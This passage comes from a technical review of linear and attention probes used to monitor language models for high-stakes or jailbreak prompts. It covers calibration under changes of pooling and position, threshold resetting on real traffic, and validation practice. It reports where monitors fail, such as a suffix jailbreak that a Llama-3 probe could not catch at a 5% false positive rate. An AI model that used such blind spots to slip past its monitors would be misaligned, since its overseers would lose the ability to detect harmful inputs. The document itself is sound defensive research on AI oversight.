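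McKenzie and colleagues plotted calibration curves for their attention, softmax-weighted and mean-pooled probes on six outside datasets. Each curve groups texts by the probability the probe gave them and shows the share of each group that GPT-4o labelled high-stakes. Most curves lie above the line of perfect calibration, so the probes generally underestimated how likely texts were to be high-stakes. Calibration was worst on the mental health texts and the doctor–patient dialogues.

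The doctor–patient test set has only 86 dialogues, so the groups are small and the curve is noisy. On the mental health texts, the probes also had a lower AUROC than language-model monitors. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes hadn't learned what counts as high-stakes there, which recalibration can't fix.

These curves don't isolate the effect of a mismatch, because each probe used the same pooling rule in training and testing. The test texts differed from the synthetic training messages in subject, style and length, and any of these could have lowered the probabilities. Half the texts in each of the six test sets were high-stakes. If only 1% of traffic were high-stakes, a group of texts that is 60% high-stakes in balanced data would be only 1.5% high-stakes, so the same probes could greatly overestimate the probability that a text is high-stakes when used on real traffic.

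*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* provides the closest comparison of calibration across pooling rules. It used probes to predict whether a language model's forecasts would prove correct, and measured their expected calibration error. This metric groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual success rate, weighted by group size. On an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, attention probes ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes, which average products of learned features across tokens, ranked forecasts about as well and were much better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 for the best one.

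Overconfidence may not be a general property of attention pooling. On a different language model, GLM-4.5-Air, an attention probe had a calibration error of 0.102, only slightly above the lowest error for any kind of probe, 0.097.

The paper also tested its covariance probe on sports questions with prompts averaging 610 tokens, compared with about 2,900 in the original test set. The calibration error rose only from 0.044 to 0.064. This is mildly reassuring about length shifts, but the sports prompts lacked the news articles that accompanied the original questions, and the probe read the model's reasoning as well as the prompt.

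The paper trained probes at seven points in the model's reasoning but read each one at the point where it was trained. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) likewise found calibration errors below 0.1 for probes tested on the kind of data they were trained on. These low errors don't show that a probe stays calibrated when the reading rule changes. A probe that gives every text the same score, equal to the overall share of positives, also has a low calibration error, although it can't distinguish between texts.

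Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, comes closer to testing calibration across positions. Klassert used probes to predict whether generated programs were correct, and trained some of them on tokens drawn at random from the last part of the response. The probes were evaluated by AUROC, F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and the Brier skill score, which compares the squared error of the probe's probabilities with the error from always predicting the overall success rate. Klassert concludes that probes can generalise across token positions, with some loss in certain settings. But training on random positions is a way to avoid a mismatch, so the results don't show how much calibration suffers when a probe trained at one fixed position is applied at another.

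*Not Just RLHF* (2026) studied how language models give in to wrong answers from other agents, using a linear classifier to read which of four answers an activation represented. The classifier had been fitted on a prompt suffix. When it was applied to prompts without that suffix, every activation shifted towards the midpoint between the classes, which made the models' behaviour appear to barely change with the number of wrong agents. The paper traced the problem to the two kinds of token having activations in separate regions, and refitted the classifier at the new position. It didn't report calibration error or test whether rescaling the old scores would have been enough.

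No published study seems to have fitted a probe under one position or pooling rule, applied it under another, and measured its calibration error while keeping the texts the same. It follows from the mathematics that probes fitted to averaged activations are overconfident on single tokens, but without such a study, the typical size of that overconfidence in language models is unknown.

### Resetting the threshold on real traffic

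There is better evidence on what a new threshold does when the texts change. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on curated instructions from the Dolly collection, then reset them on real prompts from ToxicChat. The table shows the results for their linear probe, with a target false positive rate of 5%. Recall is averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak.

| Language model | False positives on real prompts, Dolly threshold | Recall, Dolly threshold | False positives on real prompts, reset threshold | Recall, reset threshold |
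|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

Resetting the threshold fixed the false alarm rate but lowered recall by 20 to 36 percentage points. The high recall under the old threshold had depended on flagging far too many harmless prompts. Real harmless prompts scored closer to the attacks than Dolly prompts did, so measurements on Dolly overstated the separation between harmless prompts and attacks in real traffic.

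One reason is that the probe's harmless training examples included other prompts from Dolly. The probe had learned to score such prompts low, so a threshold set on Dolly prompts was too low for everything else. Thresholds set on either of two collections of real prompts carried over better to the other, though not perfectly. The harmless texts used to set a threshold should therefore come from real traffic, and not from the same source as the training data.

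The average also hides attacks that a new threshold can't catch without raising too many false alarms. Against the suffix jailbreak mentioned earlier, the probe on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.586 and caught none of the attacks at the 5% setting. Tehabsim and colleagues call this a ranking failure, as distinct from an operating-point failure, where the AUROC is high but the attacks score just below the threshold. A slightly looser threshold may repair an operating-point failure if the system can tolerate more false alarms.

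*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets they had not been trained on, and found that the best threshold shifted substantially. A threshold of 0.01 gave the highest F1 over all the datasets combined, 0.848, compared with 0.793 at the usual 0.5. Finding that threshold required labels from the test data. The paper also reports that calibration varied between datasets, so a developer can't assume that 0.01 would suit a new one.

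### How to check a probe before relying on it

A good test uses labelled texts of the lengths the monitor will process and scores them with the same rule. If the monitor raises an alarm when any token in a conversation crosses the threshold, the test should count alarms per conversation. It should also include the chat formatting and any running average the monitor uses. Long harmful texts are scarce, but a developer can place short harmful requests inside real long texts, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini.

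The developer sets the threshold on one group of harmless texts and measures false positives on another. At a true rate of 1%, a sample of 200 harmless texts would typically contain zero to five false positives, so a sample that small is weak evidence of whether the threshold is right. A sample of 1,000 would typically contain 4 to 17. The main result is recall at the false positive rate the system can tolerate, reported separately for short and long texts and, as Tehabsim and colleagues recommend, for each kind of attack. With 100 harmful texts and a true recall of 75%, the measured recall can easily be eight points too high or too low.

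If recall is too low, the developer should next fit a second probe using the deployment rule and compare it with the first on the same held-out texts. When both rank texts equally well within each range of lengths, new thresholds are enough. When the second probe ranks them much better, the old direction doesn't suit the new rule and the developer should replace it. When both rank texts badly, the chosen tokens or pooling rule may not preserve the information, and the developer should try others.

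Refitting may need few new labels. McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probes on labelled examples from the datasets where the probes would be used, and 32 examples were enough to improve the average AUROC. Starting from the probe trained on synthetic messages worked much better than training on only a few new examples, and it still helped with 256. They kept the same pooling rule when the texts changed, so refitting a probe with a new pooling rule might take more labels.
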